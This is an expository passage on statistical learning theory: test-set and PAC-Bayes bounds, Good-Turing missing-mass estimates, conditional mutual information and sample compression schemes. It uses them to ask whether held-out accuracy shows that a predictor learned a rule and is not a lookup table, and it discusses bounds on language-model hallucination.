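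Langford presents the procedure as a game in which a learner hands over a predictor and a verifier then draws fresh examples. The verifier needs only the predictor's answers. An exact version replaces the square-root formula with the binomial distribution of the number of mistakes. It can hardly be improved, because if a predictor's true error is large enough, the bound fails in exactly a fraction δ of samples. If a rule for forecasting rain is wrong on 38 of 100 days, the square-root formula puts its true error between 26 and 50 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, and the exact calculation puts it between 30 and 47. Langford recommends the exact version over the common interval of two standard deviations, which shrinks to zero width when a predictor makes no mistakes on the sample, even though its true error may not be zero.

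The complete parity table and Program A give the same answers, so the bound puts the same limit on their true error, 0.03 per cent after 10,000 held-out strings without a mistake. The bound therefore supports premise 1, the step from held-out accuracy to low true error, but none of the other three premises. To rule out a table, we also need to know what a table can score, which depends on how much of the domain its training sample covered.

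### The missing mass

The *missing mass* of a sample is the total probability of all the inputs that do not occur in it, which is the chance that the next draw will be new. Computing it exactly requires knowing the distribution, but a simple estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses only the sample. It is the number of inputs that occur exactly once divided by the number of examples, n. If 1,500 inputs occur once each among 10,000 examples, the estimate is 15 per cent.

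Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes, according to Good's account, which McAllester and Schapire (2000) retell in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. Operators chose part of each key from a book of three-letter sequences, and they tended to reuse certain ones, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had already turned up.

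The estimate works because an example's input is absent from the other n − 1 examples exactly when it occurs once in the full sample. The share of such examples therefore measures how often a draw was new compared with the other n − 1.

The expected error takes only a few lines to derive. An input with probability p is absent from all n draws with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all inputs. The same input occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n and summing gives the expected estimate, the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). The estimate is therefore too high on average by

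Σ p²(1 − p)^(n−1),

which equals 1/n times the expected total probability of the inputs that occur once. That total is between 0 and 1, so the average error is between 0 and 1/n. For 10,000 examples it is at most 0.01 percentage points.

A single sample can be further off than the average. McAllester and Schapire proved the first high-probability limits on how far. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, their best upper limit on the missing mass is 9.2 points above the estimate. Excluding a table, however, requires a *lower* limit, because we need to know that the table has not seen much. Their two-sided theorem allows a gap of 79 points at this sample size, which is nearly useless. McAllester and Ortiz improved this in 2003. From their results, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, derive a limit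 of

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/δ)/n)

in either direction, or 5.1 points in the same case.

*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) sharpened the confidence intervals further, and Skorski's *Revisiting Concentration of Missing Mass* (2020) improved them slightly with simpler proofs. The typical error is much smaller than these guarantees suggest. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, so with 10,000 examples the typical error is about 0.8 percentage points in the worst case. No other method could reduce that below about 0.5 points.

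### The ceiling for a pure table

Suppose that each input always has the same label. A table filled from the training sample is then right on every input it has stored and can go wrong only on the rest, so

accuracy = 1 − (missing mass × error rate of the default guess on unseen inputs).

If the labels are noisy, the table will also make mistakes on stored inputs, and the formula becomes an upper limit.

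For Program B, the expected missing mass is (1 − 2^−20)^10,000, or 99.05 per cent, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 50.5 per cent, as before. Someone who didn't know how many strings exist could estimate nearly the same missing mass from the sample alone. About 9,905 strings would occur exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would also be about 99 per cent. Allowing 5.1 points for sampling error, the missing mass is at least 94 per cent. If no default guess is right on more than half of the unseen strings, a table filled from this sample can't be more than 53 per cent accurate.

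A table can score much higher when the domain is small. If the task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 pairs, and the best default answer, 99, is right for only 1 per cent of them. A table filled from 10,000 uniform draws misses 36.8 per cent of the pairs on average and is about 63.6 per cent accurate. After 100,000 draws it misses 0.0045 per cent on average and is 99.996 per cent accurate, so a held-out test of ordinary size could not distinguish it from a program that adds.

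The second case also shows a weakness of the Good-Turing estimate. Most samples of 100,000 draws miss no pair, and the rest have a missing mass of at least 0.01 per cent. An estimate that averages 0.0045 per cent is therefore close in absolute terms but often wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* reports a proof that no estimator avoids this problem for every distribution. The error matters little here, because a table with so little missing mass can't be ruled out anyway.

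Unbalanced labels also raise the highest score a table can reach. If 99 per cent of card payments are honest, a table that outputs "honest" by default is right on at least about 99 per cent of new payments, even if it has stored almost none of them. We should therefore look at its accuracy on fraudulent payments separately.

A predictor whose held-out accuracy is clearly above the ceiling is not a table filled from the training sample. This conclusion doesn't depend on a code or a description length. The test works best if we first remove every test input that occurs in the training data. For the parity task, that would remove about 95 strings from a test set of 10,000. A predictor that always answers 0 has a one in two chance of being right on each remaining string, so it gets a given 100 of them all right with probability 2^−100, or roughly one in 10^30.

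A defender of the four-premise argument can therefore skip premises 2 and 3 for pure tables and rule them out directly from held-out accuracy. But this shortcut rules out only pure tables. It does not rule out a complete table that somebody filled from another source, or Program A with a list of exceptions, and it may not rule out a table that answers from the most similar stored input.

### Where the test breaks

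In Langford's game, the learner must commit to a predictor without knowing the test examples, and those examples must be independent draws from the distribution we care about. Both conditions often fail in practice, and Langford calls independence the only assumption in the theory that cannot be verified.

Contamination means that test items have leaked into the training data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions in a yes-or-no test have leaked. A table will answer those 200 correctly and get about half of the other 800 right by guessing, for a score of about 60 per cent. At δ = 0.05, the test-set bound would then put its true error at no more than about 43.9 per cent, although in a large domain the true error is close to 50 per cent. The bound fails because the test set overlaps with the training data more than future inputs will. Repeats that arise by chance are harmless, because future draws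 will repeat the training inputs just as often.

Removing exact copies may not be enough, because a test item can be a slightly altered training item. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the missing mass and its estimate to inputs with a distance between them, so that an input counts as missing only if no training input lies within a chosen distance r. With 10,000 random 20-bit strings, the missing mass falls from 99 per cent for exact matches to 82 per cent if matches may differ in one bit, and to 13 per cent if they may differ in two. Whether near matches help a predictor depends on the task. For parity, the label of a string one bit away is always wrong, because changing one bit changes the parity. If the label were whether most of the bits are ones, a neighbour's label would usually be correct. High accuracy on a test that excluded only exact copies would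 then show that the predictor is not a pure table, but not that it counts bits.

Reusing one test set can produce high scores without any learning. If 1,000 predictors each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins, the best will typically get about 66 right. Applying the test-set bound to it gives a true error of at most 46 per cent, which is false because its true error is 50 per cent. If all 1,000 predictors were fixed in advance, the union bound corrects this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(1,000/δ). That raises the limit to 56 per cent, which is correct but vacuous, since guessing already achieves 50 per cent.

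The repair fails if people use earlier scores to design later predictors. Someone could answer "no" to all 1,000 questions on a test, then change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After 1,001 submissions they would know every label and could submit every correct answer. The result is a lookup table of the test set, and its score doesn't measure accuracy on other inputs.

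The bound covers only the distribution that supplied the test examples. The addition table with 99.996 per cent accuracy answers 99 to every sum of two three-digit numbers, so it gets them all wrong, while a program that adds still gets them right. Testing on a different distribution can therefore reveal a difference that the original test could not, even though the bound no longer applies. But failure on longer numbers doesn't prove that a predictor is a table, because it might add correctly and have room for only two digits.

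### Facts that occur once in a language model's training data

The missing mass also comes up in a debate about why language models make things up. A language model assigns probabilities to texts. Developers first train it to match a large body of existing text (*pretraining*), then adjust its behaviour. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers plausible but false statements (*hallucinations*) about facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

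Their argument concerns models that are *calibrated*. Roughly, if we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group is as common in the model's output as in real text. Suppose that 20 per cent of the factual statements in real text are ones that did not occur in the training data. A calibrated model can't fill that gap by repeating its training facts more often, so it must produce unseen statements about 20 per cent of the time. It has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of these will be false. With probability at least 99 per cent,

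hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where the singleton share is the Good-Turing estimate applied to facts, and n is the number of training documents.

This requires a simplified world in which each document states at most one fact, all the training facts are true, the documents are independent draws, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala also relax the last condition, and they acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent. They exempt facts that follow a rule, such as 572 < 120,523, because a model can learn the rule.

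Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". In their version, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The answers to unseen questions have no influence on training, so we can imagine that someone picks them afterwards. Any method of sorting right answers from wrong ones will then do no better than chance on those questions. For N training examples, the error rate is at least

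singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

again with 99 per cent probability. Birthdays have 364 wrong answers each. If 20 per cent of the training examples are birthdays that occur only once, a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples must err at least 18.0 per cent of the time. With a million examples the guarantee drops to 7.7 per cent, and with 10,000 it disappears.

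Hallucination is avoidable despite the theorem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Such a system would be badly calibrated as a model of text, which is why the bound applies mainly to models fresh from pretraining. The bound also doesn't account for all errors. In the version published in 2026, they note that models have often invented book and article titles, even though real titles usually occur many times in training data. They suggest that a neural network may store information less reliably than a database.

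Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first experiments on the relationship. They trained bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts and varied how often facts were repeated. As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to 50 per cent. It stayed below the singleton share because miscalibration also rose, which is consistent with the bound. They also trained a small neural network, T5-Small, and repeated 5 per cent of the training examples ten times near the end of training. This made the model overconfident about those facts and cut hallucinations by roughly 40 per cent, without reducing accuracy from its level when they intervened.

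These results support the direction of the theory's predictions more than its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients varied with the model and the data, and in two GPT-2 models late repetition *increased* hallucinations. The neural networks were small and the facts were synthetic biographies. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tested, reviewed it.

*Innovation* (2026) bases its argument on the share of a model's statements that did not occur in its training data, rather than on calibration. If at most one in 1,000 of the possible unseen statements is true, and each is equally likely to be true, then with 95 per cent probability at least 98 per cent of the model's new statements are false. A model that only repeats its training data avoids these errors but never states a fact from outside that data.

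Kalai and colleagues also proved that a lookup table nearly attains their lower bound. The table stores every answer in the training data. For unseen questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as that response appears in real text, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most the singleton rate plus 13/√N. On facts without a pattern, no calibrated learner can do much better than this table. A predictor that scores no higher than a table may therefore still be able to learn rules, since the task may have had none to learn.

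## PAC-Bayes bounds and where they fail

The Occam bound gets looser with every bit of a predictor's description, even bits that hardly affect its answers. If a code writes out each weight of a neural network as a 32-bit number, the last bit of every weight loosens the bound, although changing that bit may have no effect. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid much of this looseness by giving a guarantee for a distribution of predictors instead of a single one.

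### From one predictor to a distribution

Suppose that for each new input we draw a predictor at random from a distribution Q and use its answer. The true error and training error of Q are the averages of those errors over predictors drawn from Q. The learner chooses Q, called the *posterior*, after seeing the data. The *prior* P is another distribution over predictors, which must be fixed before anyone sees the data. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Langford notes that the theory holds whether or not P expresses anyone's beliefs.

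The price of Q is its *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over predictors h drawn from Q.

The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on predictors that are improbable under P. If P is uniform over eight predictors and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.08 nats, which equals three bits.

David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, give this version: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

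true error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))).

A tighter version measures the gap between the two errors by the KL divergence between two biased coins, kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). It reads

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((n + 1)/δ)) / n.

Langford proves the tighter version by starting with a single fixed predictor and dividing 1 by the probability that a fresh sample would produce exactly as many mistakes as the actual sample did. This ratio is large when the number of mistakes is surprising, but its average over all samples is at most n + 1, because there are at most n + 1 possible numbers of mistakes and each contributes exactly 1. The same bound holds if we also average over predictors drawn from P, since P doesn't depend on the sample. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the ratio's average over P for the actual sample is at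 most (n + 1)/δ.

The last step uses a change-of-measure inequality to move from P to Q. For any positive quantity, the average of its logarithm under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of its average under P. This gives the right-hand side of the bound, and a standard estimate of the binomial distribution gives the left. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives a family of such inequalities from the single principle that processing two distributions in the same way cannot make them easier to tell apart.

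The Occam bound is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound, apart from a small extra term. If P gives each predictor h the probability 2^(−L(h)), and the posterior puts all its weight on a single h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) = L(h) ln 2. For the 500-bit predictor that fits 10,000 examples, this is 346.6 as before, and the bound is again about 3.5 per cent. The extra term, ln(n + 1), raises the bound by as much as making the predictor about 13 bits longer would.

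### Why a spread-out posterior costs less

Suppose the prior P assigns total probability p to the predictors that fit the training data, and let Q be P restricted to those predictors and renormalized. Then Q(h)/P(h) is 1/p for every predictor h that Q can draw, so the divergence is ln(1/p). If many predictors fit, p is large and the divergence is small.

Coding gives the same result. If a sender and a receiver share a long list of random draws from the prior, the first draw that fits the data will typically be about 1/p places down the list, so the sender can identify it with roughly log₂(1/p) bits. Any predictor that fits will do. Moran and colleagues use a learner of this kind, which draws from the prior until it finds a predictor that fits.

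For example, take a network with 1,000 weights, each a 32-bit number, and a uniform prior over all settings. Specifying one setting takes 32,000 bits. With 100,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the bound is 19.9 per cent. Suppose instead that the weights can vary independently, each within an interval covering an eighth of its range, without causing a training error. Specifying that region takes only three bits per weight, or 3,000 bits, and the bound falls to 2.1 per cent. Widening each interval to a quarter of the range would save another 1,000 bits, but if it also raised the average training error to 1 per cent, the bound would rise to 3.7 per cent.

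According to the *flat-region argument*, we can specify a solution coarsely when performance barely changes around it. "Flat" has to mean that the region holds a large share of the prior P, because the region's width depends on the units we use for the weights. Changing those units rescales P and the posterior Q alike, so the divergence between them stays the same.

Langford applies the idea to linear classifiers, which give each input feature a weight and answer according to the sign of the weighted sum. The prior for every weight is a bell curve of width 1 centred on zero. The posterior has the same shape but is centred a distance μ from zero in the direction of the learned weights. The KL divergence between the two is μ²/2, however many weights there are. With μ = 20 it is 200, or about 289 bits. If every training example has a normalized margin of 0.1 (a measure of how far it lies on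 the correct side of the boundary), a random draw from this posterior gets each one wrong 2.3 per cent of the time. With 10,000 examples, the bound on the error rate for unseen data is 6.8 per cent. The bound applies to the randomised classifier, not the original, which made no training errors.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues proved in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best available guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed among predictors drawn from the prior, so the number of parameters has no separate effect. One of their examples has two predictors, one perfect on 500 training examples and one wrong on half of them. A uniform prior over the two has an average training error of 25 per cent but gives a bound of 6.2 per cent. A prior concentrated on a single predictor with 10 per cent training error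 gives a weaker bound of 15.5 per cent, despite its lower average error.

They also calculated how good a prior has to be. To guarantee 1.5 per cent error from 60,000 handwritten digits with a common form of the bound, the prior must put at least about five trillionths of its probability on predictors with less than 1.65 per cent training error. Guessing every digit at random would achieve that training error with probability below 10^−50,000. Even if the images were already sorted perfectly into 20 groups, a prior that guessed each group's digit at random would fall short of the required probability by a factor of more than 100 million. A useful prior must therefore favour the kind of labelling that the data turn out to have.

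### A table under a uniform prior

A uniform prior over all 0/1 labellings of a finite domain favours none of them. A fraction 2^−n of these labellings agree with n given labels on n different inputs. If the posterior is uniform over that fraction, its KL divergence from the prior is n ln 2. With 10,000 different inputs, the PAC-Bayes bound on true error is 50.1 per cent.

The posterior in this case is a lookup table that flips a coin for any input it has not stored. Specifying a single labelling of all 20-bit strings would take 1,048,576 bits, but this posterior takes only 10,000 because it is spread over many labellings. Like any table, it still needs one bit for each stored label, so the bound stays vacuous. For Program B's sample, which contains about 9,952 different strings, the bound is 49.9 per cent. The table's actual error is 49.5 per cent, so the bound is high because the table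 predicts poorly.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this case of the no-free-lunch theorem with an unknown function that maps each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range. If we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, about 288 quintillion functions fit the observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Guessing that the function returns its input therefore requires a prior that favours that function.

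### Thresholds on a line

A predictor can have a poor PAC-Bayes bound and still predict well. The standard counterexample is the threshold rule, which answers 0 for positions on a line up to some cutoff and 1 beyond it. A learner only needs to place the cutoff anywhere between the highest example labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. Its true error can exceed ε only if no example fell in a stretch of probability ε on one side of the true cutoff. About ln(2/δ)/ε examples are therefore enough to keep the error within ε with probability 1 − δ. For an error of 1 per cent and δ = 0.05, that is 369 examples, regardless of the length of the line.

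Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that no PAC-Bayes bound of the standard kind can account for this success. For any learning algorithm, any sample size and any number N, however large, there is a distribution of examples, labelled by some threshold, where under every prior there is a probability of at least 1/16 that the posterior's divergence exceeds N or its true error exceeds 25 per cent. So if the algorithm's error exceeds 25 per cent in at most 1 per cent of samples, its divergence must exceed N in at least 5 per cent of samples. This holds even for priors chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

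The difficult distribution depends on the algorithm, so it matters which is chosen first. If the distribution were chosen first, we could pick 1,000 cutoffs that divide it into equally probable intervals, use a uniform prior over them and have the learner choose among them. The divergence would then be at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

Livni and Moran use Ramsey theory to find a difficult distribution for a given algorithm. Ramsey theory is the study of orderly patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. If the line has enough positions, it contains a large set of them on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels, rather than on their exact positions. The difficult distribution is uniform over this set, with the true cutoff in the middle.

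An algorithm that learns this distribution must nearly always answer 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Its probability of answering 1 must therefore jump somewhere, and because only order matters, it jumps at one of the training examples. If that example moves along the line while the others stay fixed and the order stays the same, the jump moves with it, so each position produces a different posterior. Because a prior's probabilities sum to 1, any single prior must be far from most of these posteriors. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of available positions, so it exceeds any N if the line is long enough.

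Livni and Moran's result requires an extraordinarily long line. For m examples, the number of positions must still be large after taking its logarithm m times, which they consider the result's main weakness. On a computer that stores positions as 64-bit numbers, the KL divergence from a uniform prior over all cutoffs is at most 44.4 nats, and 10,000 correctly classified examples give an error bound of 0.6 per cent.

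The theorem still matters for the argument from test scores to mechanism. A threshold is unlike a lookup table because one number determines its output for every input. If such a rule can have a vacuous bound under every prior, a vacuous bound is not evidence that a predictor is table-like. The theorem also counts against premise 2, the step from low true error to a short description. Restricting that premise to predictors that learners reach from limited data doesn't avoid the problem, because learners reach accurate thresholds from a few hundred examples, and on an unbounded line no prior gives all of them a short description.

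### Which rules are affected

The classes of rules with this problem are those with infinite *Littlestone dimension*, which is defined by a game. In each round, an opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent announces the correct one. The opponent can choose the labels during the game, as long as some rule in the class agrees with all of them. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force the learner to make.

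With thresholds, the opponent picks the middle of the range where the cutoff could still be and declares the learner's guess wrong. Each mistake halves the range, so 2^20 possible cutoffs allow 20 mistakes and an infinite line allows any number. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so they are easy to learn from random examples. By contrast, rules that answer 1 for a single input and 0 for all others have Littlestone dimension 1 even on an infinite domain, because a learner can guess 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the rule.

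Moran and colleagues collected the results that connect this game to PAC-Bayes bounds. They call a learner KL-stable if, with high probability, its posterior's divergence from some prior grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the prior may depend on the distribution but not on the sample, a class has an accurate KL-stable learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. These are also exactly the classes that can be learned under approximate differential privacy, a guarantee that replacing one person's data barely changes the output.

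### Priors that depend on the data

One way around the theorem is to choose the prior using part of the sample. A learner can find a cutoff from half of the examples, put the prior on it, and compute the bound on the other half. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero. The bound is valid, but computing it amounts to testing a predictor on held-out data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked 14 published guarantees for neural networks that used priors of this type, and an ordinary test-set bound was better in 13 cases. They concluded that such guarantees show that a network generalizes but don't explain why.

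Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, found a more effective way to use the data. They imagine a second, "ghost" sample of the same size and pair each training example with a ghost. The prior may depend on all 2n examples but not on which member of each pair the learner saw. A learner that puts its cutoff at the highest training example labelled 0 can then choose only among those 2n positions and one default for samples without a 0. With a uniform prior over these choices, the bound's complexity term is ln(2n + 1), or 9.9 for 10,000 examples, regardless of the line's length. For suitable learners of any class with VC dimension d, the term is at most about d ln(2n).

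### Recognising the training examples

Proofs in learning theory have used ghost samples since Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971). In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) built on this technique to measure how well someone could recognise the training examples from the learner's output. They draw n pairs of examples and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example the learner gets. The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is how much the learner's output reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see all the pairs. It lies between 0 and n bits. With CMI measured in nats (one bit is ln 2 nats), the average gap between training error and true error is at most √(2 · CMI/n). If the learner never makes training errors, its average true error is at most 3 · CMI/n.

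Earlier bounds used ordinary mutual information, which measures how much the output reveals about the sample. A cutoff placed exactly at a training example reveals that example's position to infinitely many digits, so this measure can be infinite even for a learner that generalizes well. Once all the pairs are known, the same cutoff reveals only one bit, which member of a pair the learner saw. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) connects the two measures through a family of bounds that approaches the older kind as the number of held-out examples goes to infinity.

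One learner that fits thresholds as well as possible has a CMI of at most ln n + 2. With 10,000 examples and no training errors, its average true error is therefore at most 0.34 per cent. Program B has a CMI of about 7,500 bits, which gives a bound on the gap of 102 per cent. Its CMI is this high because we can query it on both strings of a pair and identify the one it stored, except in the one pair in four where both have parity 0. A learner that chooses among all rules of the form "the parity of these particular bits" has a CMI of practically zero. A hundred random strings almost certainly leave only one rule that fits, so the learner's output would be the same whichever member of each pair it saw.

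These guarantees apply to averages over samples. A learner that overfits completely in one run out of 100 has a CMI of about n/100 bits, and the average gives little information about which runs overfit. CMI is also a property of the learning procedure, so a single trained predictor is not enough to determine it.

A learner can also have a high CMI and still predict accurately. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that a learner choosing among several equally good rules could encode its training data in the choice, for example in the last digits of an accurate cutoff. A variant called evaluated CMI counts only the information revealed by the predictor's errors on the paired examples. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) proves that, for every learner that fits its training data, the average true error goes to zero with more data if and only if evaluated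 CMI grows more slowly than the number of examples.

Premise 2 needs a result in this direction, from accuracy to a property of the predictor. But the property here is that the predictor's errors do not reveal which examples it was trained on, and a predictor of any length can have it. For example, a learner that ignored its data and always returned the complete parity table would have a CMI of zero, although the table takes more than a million bits.

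## Predictors rebuilt from a few training examples

If a threshold learner puts its cutoff at the highest training example labelled 0, anyone can rebuild its predictor from that example alone. *Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1986) proves a generalization bound for such predictors. The bound's penalty depends on the number of examples needed to rebuild the predictor, rather than the number of bits needed to write it down.

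A *sample compression scheme* for a class of rules consists of two functions, both fixed before the sample is seen. The *compressor* takes the whole labelled sample and outputs at most k of its examples, sometimes with a few extra bits. The *reconstructor* takes only this output and must return a predictor that correctly labels every example in the original sample, including those the compressor left out. The same k must work for every sample that some rule in the class fits, whatever the sample's size.

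In the standard example, points on a map are positive if they lie inside an unknown rectangle whose sides run north-south and east-west. The compressor keeps the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest positive points, and the reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them. This rectangle contains every positive point in the sample. It also lies inside the true rectangle, so it contains no negative points. Four examples are therefore always enough, and sometimes fewer are, because one point can be both the leftmost and the lowest. If the sample has no positive points, the compressor sends nothing and the reconstructor labels every point negative.

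### The examples left out as a test set

The Occam bound doesn't apply directly to this rectangle, because we chose the rectangle after drawing the sample. To get around this, suppose we decide before drawing a sample of 1,000 to rebuild the predictor from the examples in positions 3, 17, 240 and 801. The other 996 examples then have no influence on the predictor, so they serve as held-out data. If the predictor's true error is above ε, it fits all 996 with probability at most (1 − ε)^996.

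In reality the compressor picks the positions after seeing the sample, so we have to allow for every choice it could have made. There are about 41.4 billion ways to choose four positions out of 1,000, and the union bound multiplies the probability of failure by that number. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n, the probability that the true error exceeds ε is at most C(n, k) · (1 − ε)^(n−k). Setting this equal to δ and simplifying as before gives

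true error ≤ (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

If a predictor can be rebuilt from 4 of its 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 24.4 + 3.0 and the bound is about 2.8 per cent. With 4 of 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.37 per cent.

Each extra bit in the message adds ln 2 to the numerator. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that the Occam bound is the special case in which the scheme keeps no examples and sends only bits. For regions made up of several rectangles, they use extra bits to record which points belong to which rectangle. With two rectangles, the compressor keeps eight points and uses about 15 bits to specify their order. The bound for 1,000 examples is then 5.9 per cent.

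Their proof also covers predictors that get some training examples wrong. It counts those examples as if the compressor had kept them, and adds a term to the bound for specifying which ones they are. If the rebuilt rectangle is wrong on 10 of the 1,000 examples, the bound rises from 2.8 to 8.2 per cent.

A lookup table gets no useful guarantee from this theorem either. Program B can be rebuilt from the examples labelled 1, because it answers 0 for everything else. But about 5,000 of its 10,000 examples have that label, and there are so many ways to choose 5,000 examples that the simplified bound is 139 per cent, while the exact equation gives 75 per cent. To bring the simplified bound below 50 per cent, a scheme would have to keep fewer than about 1,500 examples.

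### Rules that no finite code can list

Writing down a rectangle takes four coordinates. If each is a 64-bit number, the description has 256 bits, and with 1,000 examples the Occam bound is 18 per cent. Specifying four of the 1,000 examples takes only about 35 bits, because their coordinates are already in the sample and the bound counts only the bits needed to identify which examples the compressor kept.

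The saving has no limit if the coordinates are real numbers. A code has only finitely many words of any given length, so it can't give short names to all the rectangles in the plane. The compression bound stays at 2.8 per cent because, as Littlestone and Warmuth note, the kept points can have any precision. PAC-Bayes bounds can be useless for thresholds on an infinite line, whatever the prior, but these thresholds can be rebuilt from just one kept example. With 10,000 examples, their compression bound is 0.12 per cent.

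*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives linear classifiers as another case. The perceptron, an early learning algorithm, changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example, which it then adds or subtracts. The misclassified examples therefore determine the final classifier. If the normalized margin is at least γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² corrections, even with infinitely many features. A margin of 0.1 means at most 100 corrections, and with 10,000 examples the error bound is about 5.7 per cent.

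### Does learnability imply compressibility?

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the converse question, whether every learnable class has a compression scheme of bounded size. This is the closest learning theory comes to premise 2, the step from low true error to a short description.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1989 that a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, or *shatter*. Rectangles can shatter four points arranged in a diamond. They can't shatter any five points, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest of them contains the rest. Their VC dimension is therefore 4, the same as the number of examples their scheme keeps. The two numbers can differ. Half-planes have VC dimension 3, but Littlestone and Warmuth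 mention a scheme for them that keeps two points.

A class that shatters arbitrarily large sets cannot have a compression scheme of bounded size. If it shatters 100 inputs, the compressor needs a different message for each of the 2^100 labellings, but there are fewer than 2^100 messages with under 20 labelled examples. This kind of counting shows that every class of VC dimension d needs a scheme of size at least d/5, and that some classes need at least d (Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues, 2026, *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs*).

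Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a constant times d examples, written O(d), are always enough. Warmuth offered $600 for a solution. Researchers found schemes of size d for several well-structured families, but the known schemes for general classes kept O(d log m) examples from a sample of size m, a number that grows with m.

Moran and Yehudayoff removed the dependence on m in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015). Their scheme combines predictors that each depend on only about d examples. Von Neumann's minimax theorem, a result about two-player games, guarantees a weighting of these predictors that puts most of the weight on the correct answer at every training example. If the compressor draws enough predictors at random from this weighting, their majority vote fits the whole sample, and the compressor only has to send the examples that each drawn predictor depends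 on.

A union bound over the m training examples shows that about log m predictors are enough, which gives the older result. Moran and Yehudayoff replaced the union bound with an argument in which the number of predictors depends on the VC dimension of the *dual* class and not on m. In the dual class, inputs and rules swap places, so each input sorts the rules by whether they answer 1 or 0. The dual's VC dimension can be nearly 2^(d+1), where d is the original class's VC dimension, so the size of the scheme is exponential in d.

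Cai and colleagues proved in November 2026 that O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits are enough for every class of VC dimension d. Doubling d slightly more than quadruples this bound on the number of examples, whereas it would roughly square an exponential bound. Cogentic, a system of several AI agents running on Google's model Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof autonomously. It had instructions to resolve the conjecture or make substantial progress, but no hints about the method. The work cost about $344. Cogentic's first scheme kept on the order of d^16 examples, ignoring logarithms, and it then reduced the exponent to 6, 3 and finally 2. Cai and colleagues later simplified the proof.

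Floyd and Warmuth's linear conjecture remains open. Nobody has found a class with two labels that needs more than d labelled examples.

### How the new scheme works

The rebuilt predictor is a weighted vote of rules from the class, so the information the compressor passes to the reconstructor must identify those rules and their weights.

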